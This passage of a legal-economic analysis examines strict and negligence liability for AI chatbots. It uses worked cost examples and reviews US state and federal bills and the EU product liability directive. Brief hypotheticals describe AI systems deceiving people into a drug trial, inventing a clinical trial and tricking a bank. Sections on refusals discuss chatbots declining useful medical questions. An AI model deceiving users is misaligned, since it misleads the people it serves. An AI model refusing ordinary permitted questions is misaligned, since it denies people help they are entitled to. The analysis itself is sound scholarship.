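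Shavell uses this result to explain why courts apply strict liability to using explosives and keeping wild animals. Those activities are distinctive and risky, while the people they hurt are usually just going about their lives, like the cyclist hit by a driver having a seizure. Courts usually also require that the activity be uncommon, which would be hard to show for chatbots. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) argues against that requirement.

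### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot causes 50 injuries a year, each costing $1 million. The developer can buy Safeguard A, a filter that catches questions about stopping a prescription, for $20 million a year, and it prevents 30 injuries. Safeguard B, human review of doubtful answers, costs $15 million and prevents 10 more. Only A saves more than it costs, so a court that weighs cost against risk would fault the developer for leaving out A but not B.

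Project C is research into why the model tends to agree with users who have already made up their minds. It costs $5 million a year and would prevent 10 of the 20 injuries that remain after A. No court would fault the developer for not doing it, because an injured user cannot point to a known precaution that the developer failed to take.

| Safeguards (invented figures, $ million a year) | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability | Total cost to everyone |
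|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| A and C | 25 | 35 | 35 |

Under negligence, a developer with no safeguards pays for the 30 injuries that A would have prevented. Once it buys A, it owes nothing for the other 20, so project C would add $5 million to its costs and save it nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those 20 injuries, and C reduces its yearly cost from $40 million to $35 million. Its cost equals the total cost in every row, so it has the same reason as everyone else to reject B, and its cheapest choice is also the best one for society.

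In this example, negligence liability already prevents 30 of the 40 injuries worth preventing, and strict liability prevents the other 10. In the table, every injured person with a good negligence claim wins, so strict liability could add more in practice. Suppose only half of the 30 injured people could prove that the developer should have bought A, because the evidence is in the developer's own files. The developer would then owe $15 million without A, so it would not spend $20 million to buy it.

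Strict liability removes that problem, but its incentive depends just as heavily on proof of causation. If only half of all injured users could show that the chatbot caused their injuries, a strictly liable developer would pay $25 million with no safeguards. With A it would pay $30 million ($20 million for the filter and $10 million in damages), so it would leave A out. A legislator who wants the incentive to work therefore has to consider how hard causation is to prove. It is hard to prove in the medication case because the seizure might have happened anyway.

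### Research and deployment choices

Shavell's 1980 article contains the reasoning behind project C. He noted that under negligence, companies will do too little research on safety technology if courts leave it out of the standard of care, a point he credited to the legal scholar Richard Posner. Weil's proposal for AI builds on the same gap. He observes that when someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip at all. He expects courts to treat AI companies similarly. A company that does the standard training, testing and evaluation would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that its guardrails were unlikely to work. Courts would probably not examine the decision to release a poorly understood model.

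In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil adds that regulators have much the same difficulty. They can require established safety practices, but they are badly placed to make companies look for new ones. He argues that a company that expects to pay for whatever harm remains always has a reason to look.

Weil is mainly concerned with much larger disasters, for which no company could pay. He would let juries award punitive damages after a near miss, to charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of compensation. Weil acknowledges that present law would rarely allow this, because punitive damages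 normally require malice or recklessness. The medication case doesn't need these punitive damages, since the developer can afford to compensate one man.

The research argument holds only under some wordings of the statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats a language model's design as free of defects if no better design was available when the company designed it. If the statute covers only design defects in that sense, a developer owes nothing for the 20 remaining injuries until somebody has done project C. Only liability for harm, with no defect required, gives a developer a reason to do that research first. Once the research has succeeded and others know about it, courts could treat using its results as part of reasonable care, and negligence liability would then push every developer to adopt them.

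Weil also concedes that safety research is partly a public good, meaning that others benefit from it without paying. Suppose project C cost $15 million instead of $5 million, and three developers could each use the results to prevent 10 injuries. Together they would save $30 million, but none would pay $15 million to save itself $10 million. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for such research. Strict liability should give developers a stronger incentive to do work they can use directly, such as testing their own models on questions about withdrawing from common drugs.

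### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability beyond its assets gives it no further reason to be careful. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay all that it is liable for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the problem as acute for AI legal services, because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability, but adds that for companies with considerable assets it matters only in large catastrophes.

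Strict liability can even lead a small company to take less care than it would under negligence. Suppose a start-up's chatbot causes the same 50 injuries, and the company has $25 million to spend on safeguards and damages. Under negligence, it buys project A for $20 million, owes no damages, and keeps $5 million. Under strict liability, it would still owe $20 million in damages after buying A, with only $5 million left to pay them. Adding project C would use up that $5 million and leave $10 million of damages unpaid. Since the company goes bankrupt whatever it does, it has no financial reason to buy any safeguard.

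The usual remedy is to require companies to carry insurance or hold enough capital. A judgment-proof company will not buy insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses it can already escape. Without an insurance or capital requirement, strict liability works best on large developers, which can pay for injuries like those in the medication case, and worst on lightly funded companies that build medical or legal services on someone else's model.

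### Costs passed on to customers

In Shavell's model, companies that raise their prices to cover liability still have the same incentive to take care, and the higher price is part of how the rule works. Critics sometimes say that liability cannot improve safety if companies pass it on this way. Suppose the developer in the worked example has ten million subscribers. With A and C, its safeguards and damages come to $3.50 per subscriber a year. A strictly liable rival that skipped C would have to recover $4.00, so the safer company can charge less even if both pass on the full amount.

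The invented figures also suggest that the effect on activity level might be small. Under negligence the developer's costs are $2.00 per subscriber, and strict liability adds $1.50, which would hardly change how many people subscribe. The price discourages risky use even less where the service is free or the subscription covers unlimited use, because users then pay nothing extra to ask a risky question. Shavell found a similar problem with lawnmowers. If the maker is strictly liable, the price of the mower reflects its risks, but that price doesn't discourage the owner from mowing too often once he has bought it.

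For chatbots, the developer probably makes the main activity decision. It can choose which kinds of question the model answers and who it offers the service to, and a few dollars on a subscription do not reflect what users gain or lose from those choices.

### Refusing useful answers

A developer can also avoid injuries by making its chatbot refuse. Refusal costs little to implement, and people harmed because a chatbot refused to answer will seldom have a claim. Tone's prediction that developers would restrict practical answers is therefore plausible.

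Whether it comes true depends on how much of an answer's value reaches the developer as revenue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 10 injuries left after A and C all come from questions about medicines, and that the answers to those questions are worth $30 million a year to users. If refusing to answer them would lose a strictly liable developer $4 million in subscriptions but save it $10 million in damages, it refuses, and users lose $30 million of value to avoid $10 million of harm. If refusing would lose it $12 million because more users would leave for a rival, it keeps answering.

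In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worried more generally that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil replied that properly applied strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. He accepted that AI development may benefit people who don't pay for it, but thought governments should reward this with grants, tax credits and prizes instead of letting companies leave the costs of harm to others. Such rewards work reasonably well for research but are a much less convincing solution for ordinary advice, since no government is likely to pay a developer for each sound answer about a prescription. A legislator who adopts strict liability for advice has to expect some refusals that leave people worse off.

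A negligence rule can cause over-refusal too. Shavell's 2005 survey shows that when courts misjudge how careful a company was, companies tend to take more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra care can protect them from paying the full damages. Under strict liability, the dangerous mistakes are about causation. If a developer has to pay for injuries its chatbot did not cause, Shavell's analysis predicts that it will either take excessive care or withdraw from the activity. If juries often blamed the chatbot for seizures that would have happened anyway, refusing all questions about epilepsy drugs would become the safest business decision, however accurate the chatbot's answers were.

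The available evidence shows that developers' priorities affect how often chatbots refuse requests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of liability. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested how 23 chatbots from 2023 onward responded to requests for legal advice. Developers had trained the early ones to avoid giving it, but popular newer models refuse less often and prioritize helpfulness, likely because of competition. Since developers can loosen or tighten refusals on a whole subject, they could reverse this change if liability made each answer more expensive.

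Blunt refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small models on harmless requests, with and without an opening statement that the user had official authority. The models refused more often when the statement was included, and the increase was much larger in French than in German. A developer that tightened refusals because of liability would probably turn away some nurses and pharmacists along with the patients it was worried about.

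### Users' care and companies' reputations

The prospect of compensation probably reduces users' care less than Shavell's simplest model predicts. In that model, fully compensated victims take no care because money makes them whole. But the chance of a jury award for a brain injury is unlikely to persuade someone to stop taking an anti-seizure drug on a chatbot's advice. The effect is more plausible for financial harm, where damages can replace exactly what the user lost. If a statute guaranteed full recovery for bad tax advice, some users might stop checking it.

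Comparative fault deals with most of this if the statute keeps it. However, juries must then decide whether the user should have phoned his doctor. Strict liability means courts don't have to judge the developer's care, but as Shavell notes, a defence based on the victim's conduct removes part of that advantage.

Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful, since people may abandon a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Whether that is enough depends on what users know. In Shavell's restaurant example, customers who know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning will avoid the dirty ones, and liability is unnecessary. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so none has a reason to improve. Chatbot users are closer to the second case. They may have heard that chatbots make mistakes, but few could say which one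 is most reliable about epilepsy drugs. Published test results could help, if users read them and the tests resembled the questions people ask.

A negligence rule is enough to make the developer take proper care when users know only the average risk. If users underestimate even the average, the rule still leads the developer to buy Safeguard A, but people use the chatbot too much because they ignore the injuries that remain. Shavell found that strict liability with a defence corrects this for services that people buy one at a time, because the price then includes the risk. No liability rule fully corrects it when people pay a flat fee for unlimited use. Compensation also doesn't make the mistake harmless when the risk is death, because the person who died cannot be compensated, even if survivors such as Bowen Wan's parents recover damages.

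When users misjudge risk, this also weakens the case for leaving the matter to contracts, as Ball prefers. Users could in principle pay more for a service that promises to compensate them. But Shavell points out that people who underestimate a risk will notice the higher price and undervalue the promise, so they will tend to choose a weak guarantee or none.

This commercial pressure doesn't protect the cyclist, who has no subscription to cancel. The driver may choose a chatbot based on price and convenience, with little thought for other people on the road. Shavell's results therefore support strict liability more clearly for third parties than for users, which fits Weil's decision to help design a bill that excludes users.

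### When liability reduces safety spending

Shavell assumed that the company facing liability sells directly to the public, but many chatbots have a separate developer and deployer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer supplying several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give unqualified legal advice. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each deployer then negotiates a fee for the AI model, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

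In the main version only the deployers pay for accidents. The developer still spends something on safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may spend too little because the fee does not give it the full benefit. Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. In that version, safety spending rises and falls with the product of two terms:

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ)

The second term covers accident costs that more safety training can reduce, and *b*ₚ is the part that liability adds. Raising *b*ₚ gives everyone more reason to spend on safety. The first term reflects how profitable the business is. In it, *w* is the cost of running the model, *a* covers the deployers' other costs that safety training cannot reduce, and *a*ₚ is the new liability that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. Raising *a*ₚ lowers profits and output, which lowers the return on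 safety spending.

Either effect can outweigh the other, as some invented percentages show. If new liability lowers the first term by 5 percent and raises the second by 20 percent, their product rises by 14 percent, so safety spending goes up. If it raises the second term by only 2 percent, the product falls by about 3 percent and safety spending goes down. The result depends on how much of the new liability companies can avoid by making the model safer.

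Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from deployers to the developer, without adding any, changes only the fees. The developer charges more to cover the risk, and the deployers pay correspondingly less in damages. This seems to conflict with *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which warns that any party able to reduce harm will under-invest if it faces no liability. The results differ because, in this version of Tsoy's model, the developer and each deployer negotiate the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee, so they can agree on precautions whoever bears the loss. The warning does apply when a small deployer accepts a large developer's standard terms without negotiating.

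The model is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. It covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes, and Tsoy has not estimated its terms using data from real companies. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it cannot show whether developers would respond to liability by making their chatbots refuse more questions.

In practice, the liability that safety work cannot reduce would include awards for injuries the chatbot did not cause and the cost of defending meritless suits. In the worked example, an extra $8 million a year of such costs would not change the developer's choice of safeguards, because project C would still save it $5 million. Tsoy's model gives a different result because sales can shrink, which leaves fewer accidents to prevent and less reason to pay for preventing them. Injuries might still fall even as safety spending fell,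 because chatbots would be answering fewer questions.

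## Drafting the rule: who pays, to whom and for which harms

The harms a statute makes a developer pay for determine how far the developer can reduce its liability by making its model safer. Recent bills would make companies pay for AI conduct that would be wrongful in a person, for defective products, or for advice that only licensed professionals may give. Most of these bills have stalled. Of the American bills, only California's AB 316 has become law, and it leaves existing fault rules unchanged. The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

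### Judging the machine as if it were a person

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) makes developers liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". A developer is anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one (adjusts it with additional data). The bill sets no minimum size, so a start-up that fine-tunes a small model for medical questions is a developer, as is OpenAI. A company that offers someone else's model unchanged is not a developer.

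The developer pays only if the AI system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong such as battery or fraud) or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. The jury therefore judges the chatbot's answer as if a person had given it and ignores how carefully the company tested its model. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was at fault, but does have to prove something very like fault by the AI system.

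In the medication case, the result depends on which human the jury compares the chatbot to. A pharmacist who told a patient with epilepsy to stop his drug at once would be careless by any professional standard, so that comparison gives the user a good claim. A friend who gave the same advice over dinner would probably owe him no duty of care, and without a duty there is no negligence. The company would cite its small print as evidence that it offered general information, not a pharmacist's services.

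One of the bill's defences refers to "humans who perform the same function", but no clause explains how to identify the function of a product that both drafts wedding speeches and discusses seizures. TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026), a letter from a technology industry group, calls the human standard unworkable for general-purpose models for this reason. A drafter could meet much of the objection by naming the standard, for instance by holding any system that answers a question about a person's own treatment to the standard of a licensed professional.

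Even then, many people harmed by an answer would recover nothing. Suppose the chatbot had given the man the tapering schedule on the drug's label and he had a seizure anyway. A careful pharmacist might have given the same answer, so the developer would owe nothing. Under strict liability for harm, it would pay. Bowen Wan's parents could have the same problem if they base their claim on the 25-day taper, which was slower than the label's minimum. They would have a stronger claim based on the alleged advice to keep the plan from her doctor, which no careful professional would give.

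The human standard also weakens the incentive that strict liability is supposed to create. In the worked example, project C cost $5 million a year and prevented ten injuries of $1 million each. If a careful professional would have made six of those ten mistakes, the developer would owe damages for only four. Project C would then save the developer $4 million, less than its $5 million cost, so the developer would skip it. The human standard gives developers a reason to match a careful person but no reason to do better, even where doing better is cheap. However, it also gives them less reason to refuse questions, because they owe nothing for answers a careful professional would have given.

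TechNet makes the broader claim that liability regardless of care removes any incentive to invest in safety. Shavell's analysis contradicts this for any company that can pay its damages.

A claim under H 8052 also fails if the user intended the system's conduct or negligently caused it. The man's mistake, acting on the answer without phoning his doctor, came after the answer and did not cause it, so on a literal reading this rule does not bar his claim. It might if he had carelessly failed to mention his epilepsy when he asked the question. The bill has no clause on comparative fault, so a court would have to decide whether his failure to phone reduces the award.

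The same condition applies to any intermediary that fine-tuned the system or built software around it. Read literally, it has the odd effect of exempting a careless start-up from the strict liability that a careful one would face. Suppose a start-up carelessly fine-tunes a large developer's model, and this causes the wrong answer. The strict claim would fail against everyone, including the start-up, because the conduct resulted from an intermediary's negligence. The user would have to prove that negligence in an ordinary suit.

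### Intent, and blaming the machine

Many torts and crimes depend on what a person intended or knew, and a company could argue that software has no intentions. Under H 8052, the jury must presume that the system had the relevant state of mind if a person who acted as it did would have had it, unless the evidence persuades them otherwise. The developer cannot rebut this presumption simply by arguing that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

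TechNet objects that this is a legal fiction, since AI systems generate outputs from statistical patterns. It is, but jurors can apply it without believing that software has intentions. Fraud requires knowledge and intent, so without a fiction like this, a victim could recover if an AI agent carelessly lost his savings but not if it tricked his bank into sending them to a stranger.

The presumption matters little in the medication case because negligence depends on how a reasonable person would have acted, not on what the adviser was thinking. It would matter if the chatbot had invented a clinical trial to reassure the man and he sued over the deception.

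California enacted a narrower rule on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In California, the company in the medication case therefore could not argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The statute would still allow the company to dispute causation and foreseeability and to argue that others were at fault. The user would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. The company may be able to reintroduce part of the forbidden argument by disputing foreseeability. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee. A company could cite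 this to argue that it was not careless.

### Defences that reach beyond the bill

H 8052 excludes defamation, so it would not help someone in the position of Mark Walters, the radio host. The bill probably excludes it because *Gertz* limits no-fault liability for defamation. The rest of the bill could still face a First Amendment challenge, because a claim over false medical advice also seeks damages for words.

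The bill gives developers two complete defences. The first applies if the developer proves that its system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The second covers a "capabilities failure", in which the system performs less well than the user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. An example would be a chatbot that missed a rare drug interaction that a competent pharmacist would also have missed.

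These defences seem to add little, because a user could not prove negligence if the chatbot had met the human standard of care. They also confuse the burden of proof, because the claimant has to prove that the system's conduct was negligent and the developer has to prove that it was not. A judge would have to decide who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The defences also apply to every kind of liability, "including liability under the common law or existing statutes". Today, a user who cannot show that the answer was worse than a careful human's, but can show that a cheap filter would have prevented his injury, might win a design-defect claim. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat that claim by proving that the chatbot met the human standard. As worded, the bill would take away some claims that injured people already have, although its opponents attack it as strict liability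 and TechNet calls the two defences narrow.

The bill's predecessor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), avoided this by applying both defences only to strict liability. Anyone borrowing from Rhode Island should use the older wording unless they mean to replace existing law. Shortening the text also left a gap in the 2026 bill, H 8052. The defences protect a "covered model", but H 8052 omits H 5224's definition of that term, so a claimant could argue that the defences protect nothing.

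The problems may remain theoretical. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists the last action as a committee's 26 March 2026 recommendation to hold the bill for further study.

### Users, third parties and large models

H 5224 and its Senate counterpart, S 358, covered only injuries to non-users. The Senate sponsor, Victoria Gu, described the concern as accidental harm "that the user never intended", and Weil called the bill balanced and "innovation-friendly", according to What's Up Newp, a local news site. Committees put both versions aside in early 2025. The 2026 bill drops the restriction to non-users, but a letter opposing it, the Rhode Island Business Coalition's *H.8052, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), still described it as covering harm to non-users.

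The New York State Assembly's *A. 8833* also makes developers strictly liable and excludes defamation. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), it covers only harm to non-users, includes the same two defences as the Rhode Island bills, and went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026. The man with epilepsy would have no claim under it, however bad the answer. The cyclist might have one if the court accepted that a human adviser would have owed a duty to strangers on the road.

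The company could also defend itself against the cyclist's claim under A8833 by using the condition that the developer escapes liability if the user intended or reasonably anticipated the system's conduct. The driver had seen a notice advising him to check important information, so the company would argue that he could have anticipated a wrong answer. If a court agreed, a notice under a chat window would defeat the claims of people who had never seen it. But a court might well reply that expecting occasional mistakes is different from expecting this one. H 8052 avoids the argument because it refers to the user's negligence instead of what the user anticipated.

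H 5224 does not define "user", and death cases show why a statute needs to. Nothing suggests that Bowen Wan's parents consulted ChatGPT about her drug. They look like injured non-users if they claim for their own loss, but they are bringing a user's claim if they claim on behalf of their daughter's estate. A legislator who wants to exclude users should specify whether the exclusion covers their families.

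H 5224 and A8833 also apply only to large models. H 5224 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million in training costs, with lower figures for companies that spend heavily on fine-tuning a model of that size. This threshold suits the catastrophes Weil mainly writes about but is much less suitable for medical advice, since a small model can give the same wrong answer about a seizure drug as a large one.

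Removing the size limit creates a problem for people who release models for others to use freely. As TechNet points out, H 8052 could make them liable for injuries from products they had no part in building. The European directive deals with this by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Advice reserved to licensed professions

New York's S7263 began as a much stricter rule about advice. The early wording, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred a chatbot's owner from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The ban covered medicine and a list of other professions, and a parallel clause covered law. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. An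 even earlier draft, on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), simply barred medical and psychological advice.

The man with epilepsy would have had a strong claim. He would have argued that telling a particular patient to stop a prescribed drug is practising medicine. If the court agreed, he would have had to prove that the answer caused his injury, but not that the company was careless, the chatbot was defective or the answer was wrong. A notice that he was talking to a machine would not have protected the company.

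This version would also have produced the most refusals. Sound medical advice would have broken the rule as much as dangerous advice, so a company could have complied only by declining to answer. Better accuracy would have reduced the damages the company owed but would not have made the service lawful.

The bill made the company that runs the chatbot pay, and excluded developers that only license their technology to it. In the medication case, the same company developed the model and runs the chatbot. But if a small pharmacy app had licensed the model from a large developer, the user could have sued only the app under this bill, and the app might have been unable to pay. A small app that accepts the developer's standard terms cannot bargain for a safer model and may be unable to retrain the one it gets.

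New York's S.7263 went further than its sponsor's description. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argued that people should be able to seek damages over chatbots that pretend to hold licences. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objected that the bill imposed liability even when a chatbot made no false claim to a licence. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) supported the goal of stopping fraudulent impersonation but opposed the bill as drafted. The New York State Bar Association's technology committee, whose members compete with chatbots for some of their work, backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026).

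The New York State Senate amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) on 26 May 2026. Under the current text, a company breaks the law only if it knowingly permits a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional. The company cannot argue in its defence that it thought a chatbot could lawfully practise medicine, but it is not liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards. The bill no longer allows private suits, so enforcement falls to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

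The new wording addresses the objection about breadth but removes the right to damages that Gonzalez had argued for, though the official title still refers to "liability for damages". The man with epilepsy would gain nothing from this version because his chatbot never claimed to be a doctor, and he could not have sued under the bill even if it had. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Assembly version was ready for a final vote on 1 June and that the Senate bill went to the Rules Committee on 5 June.

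### Strict and fault-based claims in one bill

The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), would treat AI systems as products, settling by statute a question that Judge Conway answered only provisionally in *Garcia*. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, supports it. The bill has not left committee, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

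Some claims under the bill require proof of carelessness. The user could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the chatbot. He would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Or he could argue that the developer was careless about instructions and warnings, but he would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

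Other claims do not depend on carelessness. A developer pays if its product does not meet an express promise, such as an advertisement that the chatbot's medical answers are reliable. The developer also pays for harm from a product in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use or misuse it in foreseeable ways, even if the developer took all possible care.

The AI LEAD Act does not define "defective condition", a phrase that recalls the American Law Institute's 1965 rule. If the phrase includes design flaws, the user can sue under the strict clause without proving carelessness, and the Act imposes strict liability for design defects. The company would reply that the alternative-design requirement governs every claim that a product is dangerous because of its design. The strict clause would then cover only faults such as a corrupted copy of the model, and the Act would mostly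 restate present law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* follows a similar pattern, but its synopsis lists only design, warning and warranty claims. Drafters who want strict liability for design defects should write it explicitly, and others should omit the extra clause, as Illinois apparently did.

The federal bill also makes it easier to prove a defect in a language model, whose faults experts cannot trace to a line of code. In a design claim, a court may infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident is of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. The user would argue that a properly working chatbot doesn't tell people to stop anti-seizure drugs overnight, and the company would answer that even well-made models sometimes give wrong answers.

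The developer is the main payer. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A deployer also pays in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. Someone injured by a bankrupt developer's model could therefore claim against a solvent company that had been offering it to the public. Companies may not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

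The AI LEAD Act does not amend Section 230, although Congress could. The bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the injury happened earlier. That would help people hurt before the law passed, but it can't improve safety decisions companies have already made.

### Whether European law covers bad information

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer as its manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable without proof of carelessness, but only for defective products. They pay for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a person who only lost money by following a chatbot's tax advice has no claim under it.

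It is unclear whether the directive covers the medication case. The directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, say that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. *KRONE*, the horseradish case, supports the same distinction. The company would argue that its chatbot's answer is information and that nothing else about the software hurt anyone.

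The user's lawyer would reply that the defect lies in the software that composed the answer. Under one of the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is responsible when that behaviour causes harm. The directive also allows a court to find a smoke alarm defective for failing to give a warning, and a silent alarm hurts people only by leaving them uninformed. The user seems to have the better argument, since a chatbot's answers don't much resemble the fixed content of e-books and media files, but the directive does not settle the point.

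If the directive applies, the user has to prove that the chatbot lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer in the small print would not decide the case. The company also could not exclude its liability by contract. Releasing a better model would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The directive makes proof easier. Once the user presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. A seizure is a typical result of stopping such a drug abruptly, although the user might still have to show that he stopped because of the answer. Where technical complexity makes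 proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption, for example with evidence that something else triggered the seizure.

These presumptions affect safety as well as compensation, because strict liability encourages safeguards only to the extent that injured users can prove causation. Making causation easier to prove strengthens that incentive, but it also makes companies more likely to pay for seizures their chatbots did not cause.

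A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence would probably fail in the medication case, because the developer could have found the problem by asking its own chatbot about seizure drugs. It would work better for the flaws that project C was meant to find, so the directive gives developers less reason to pay for that kind of research than liability for harm would. The user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. If another company had built the developer's model into its own product, the user could claim the full amount from either company.

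Member states must have national laws implementing the new directive in force by 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, unless a later update changes one so substantially that it counts as new. Someone injured by an older model in 2027 may therefore have to rely on the old law, which does not expressly mention software. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December and the old one covers those placed before that date, so neither literally covers a product launched that day.

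The European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* describes its new duties to disclose information and its rebuttable presumptions about breach and causation. These would have made fault easier to prove, but liability would still have depended on it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the Commission's reason for abandoning the proposal: it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Claims outside the product directive, including those over bad financial advice, therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

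### The rules side by side

Wherever the user has a claim, he must prove that the answer caused his injury, although a European court may presume part of that.

| Rule | Who pays | Who can claim | Harm covered | Main defences | Medication case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 (held in committee) | Developer, including a company that fine-tunes | Anyone injured | "Injuries", undefined; not defamation | System met the human standard of care; capabilities failure | User probably wins if the jury compares the chatbot with a pharmacist, and loses if it compares it with a friend |
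| New York A8833 (in committee) | Developer of a large model | Non-users only | Injuries; not defamation | The same two | User has no claim; the cyclist might |
| New York S7263, early text (replaced) | Company running the chatbot, not a mere licensor | Anyone harmed | Actual damages from advice reserved to licensed professions | Disclaimers do not count | User probably wins |
| New York S7263, amended May 2026 (not enacted) | Company running the chatbot, in penalties | Attorney general only | Impersonation of a licensed professional | No knowledge; user got round the safeguards | User has no claim under the bill |
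| AI LEAD Act (in committee) | Developer; deployer in some cases | Individuals, groups and attorneys general | Harm to consumers and businesses | Reasonable care, for design and warning claims only | Depends on whether "defective condition" includes design |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer, including the AI developer | Any injured individual | Death, injury, non-professional property and data | Undiscoverable defect; user's own fault | Probably covered if the court treats the answer as the software's behaviour and not as information |
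| California AB 316 (in force) | As under existing law | As under existing law | As under existing law | Bars only the argument that the AI acted autonomously | User must still prove carelessness or a defect |

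## Estimating how many suits would follow and how many would lack merit

A no-fault rule determines who may sue, but far fewer people will find it worthwhile. After a serious injury, whether someone sues usually depends on whether a lawyer will take the case for a contingency fee. An estimate of the number of suits should therefore include both the cases lawyers would accept and those people would file without a lawyer.

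### The contingency lawyer's sum

Suppose a lawyer takes a third of any recovery and expects to spend $100,000 in time and expert fees on a case about chatbot advice. (These figures and the ones in the table are invented.) If a client has a 5 percent chance of winning $200,000, the lawyer's expected fee is about $3,300, and the lawyer turns him away. If a client has a 20 percent chance of winning $5 million, the expected fee is about $333,000, and the lawyer may well accept the case even though this client will probably lose too.

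On this calculation, lawyers would select claims by size at least as much as by merit. A client certain to win $200,000 would bring the lawyer only $67,000, which wouldn't cover the costs of the case, so the lawyer would refuse it. A $5 million claim would cover its costs if the chance of winning were above 6 percent.

Removing the need to prove carelessness raises every plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose jurors would find the company careless in one case out of four, whatever they thought about causation.

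| Claim | Chance of proving causation | Expected fee under negligence | Expected fee under strict liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | $3,300 | $13,300 |
| $1 million | 80% | $66,700 | $266,700 |
| $5 million | 80% | $333,300 | $1,333,300 |
| $5 million | 10% | $41,700 | $166,700 |

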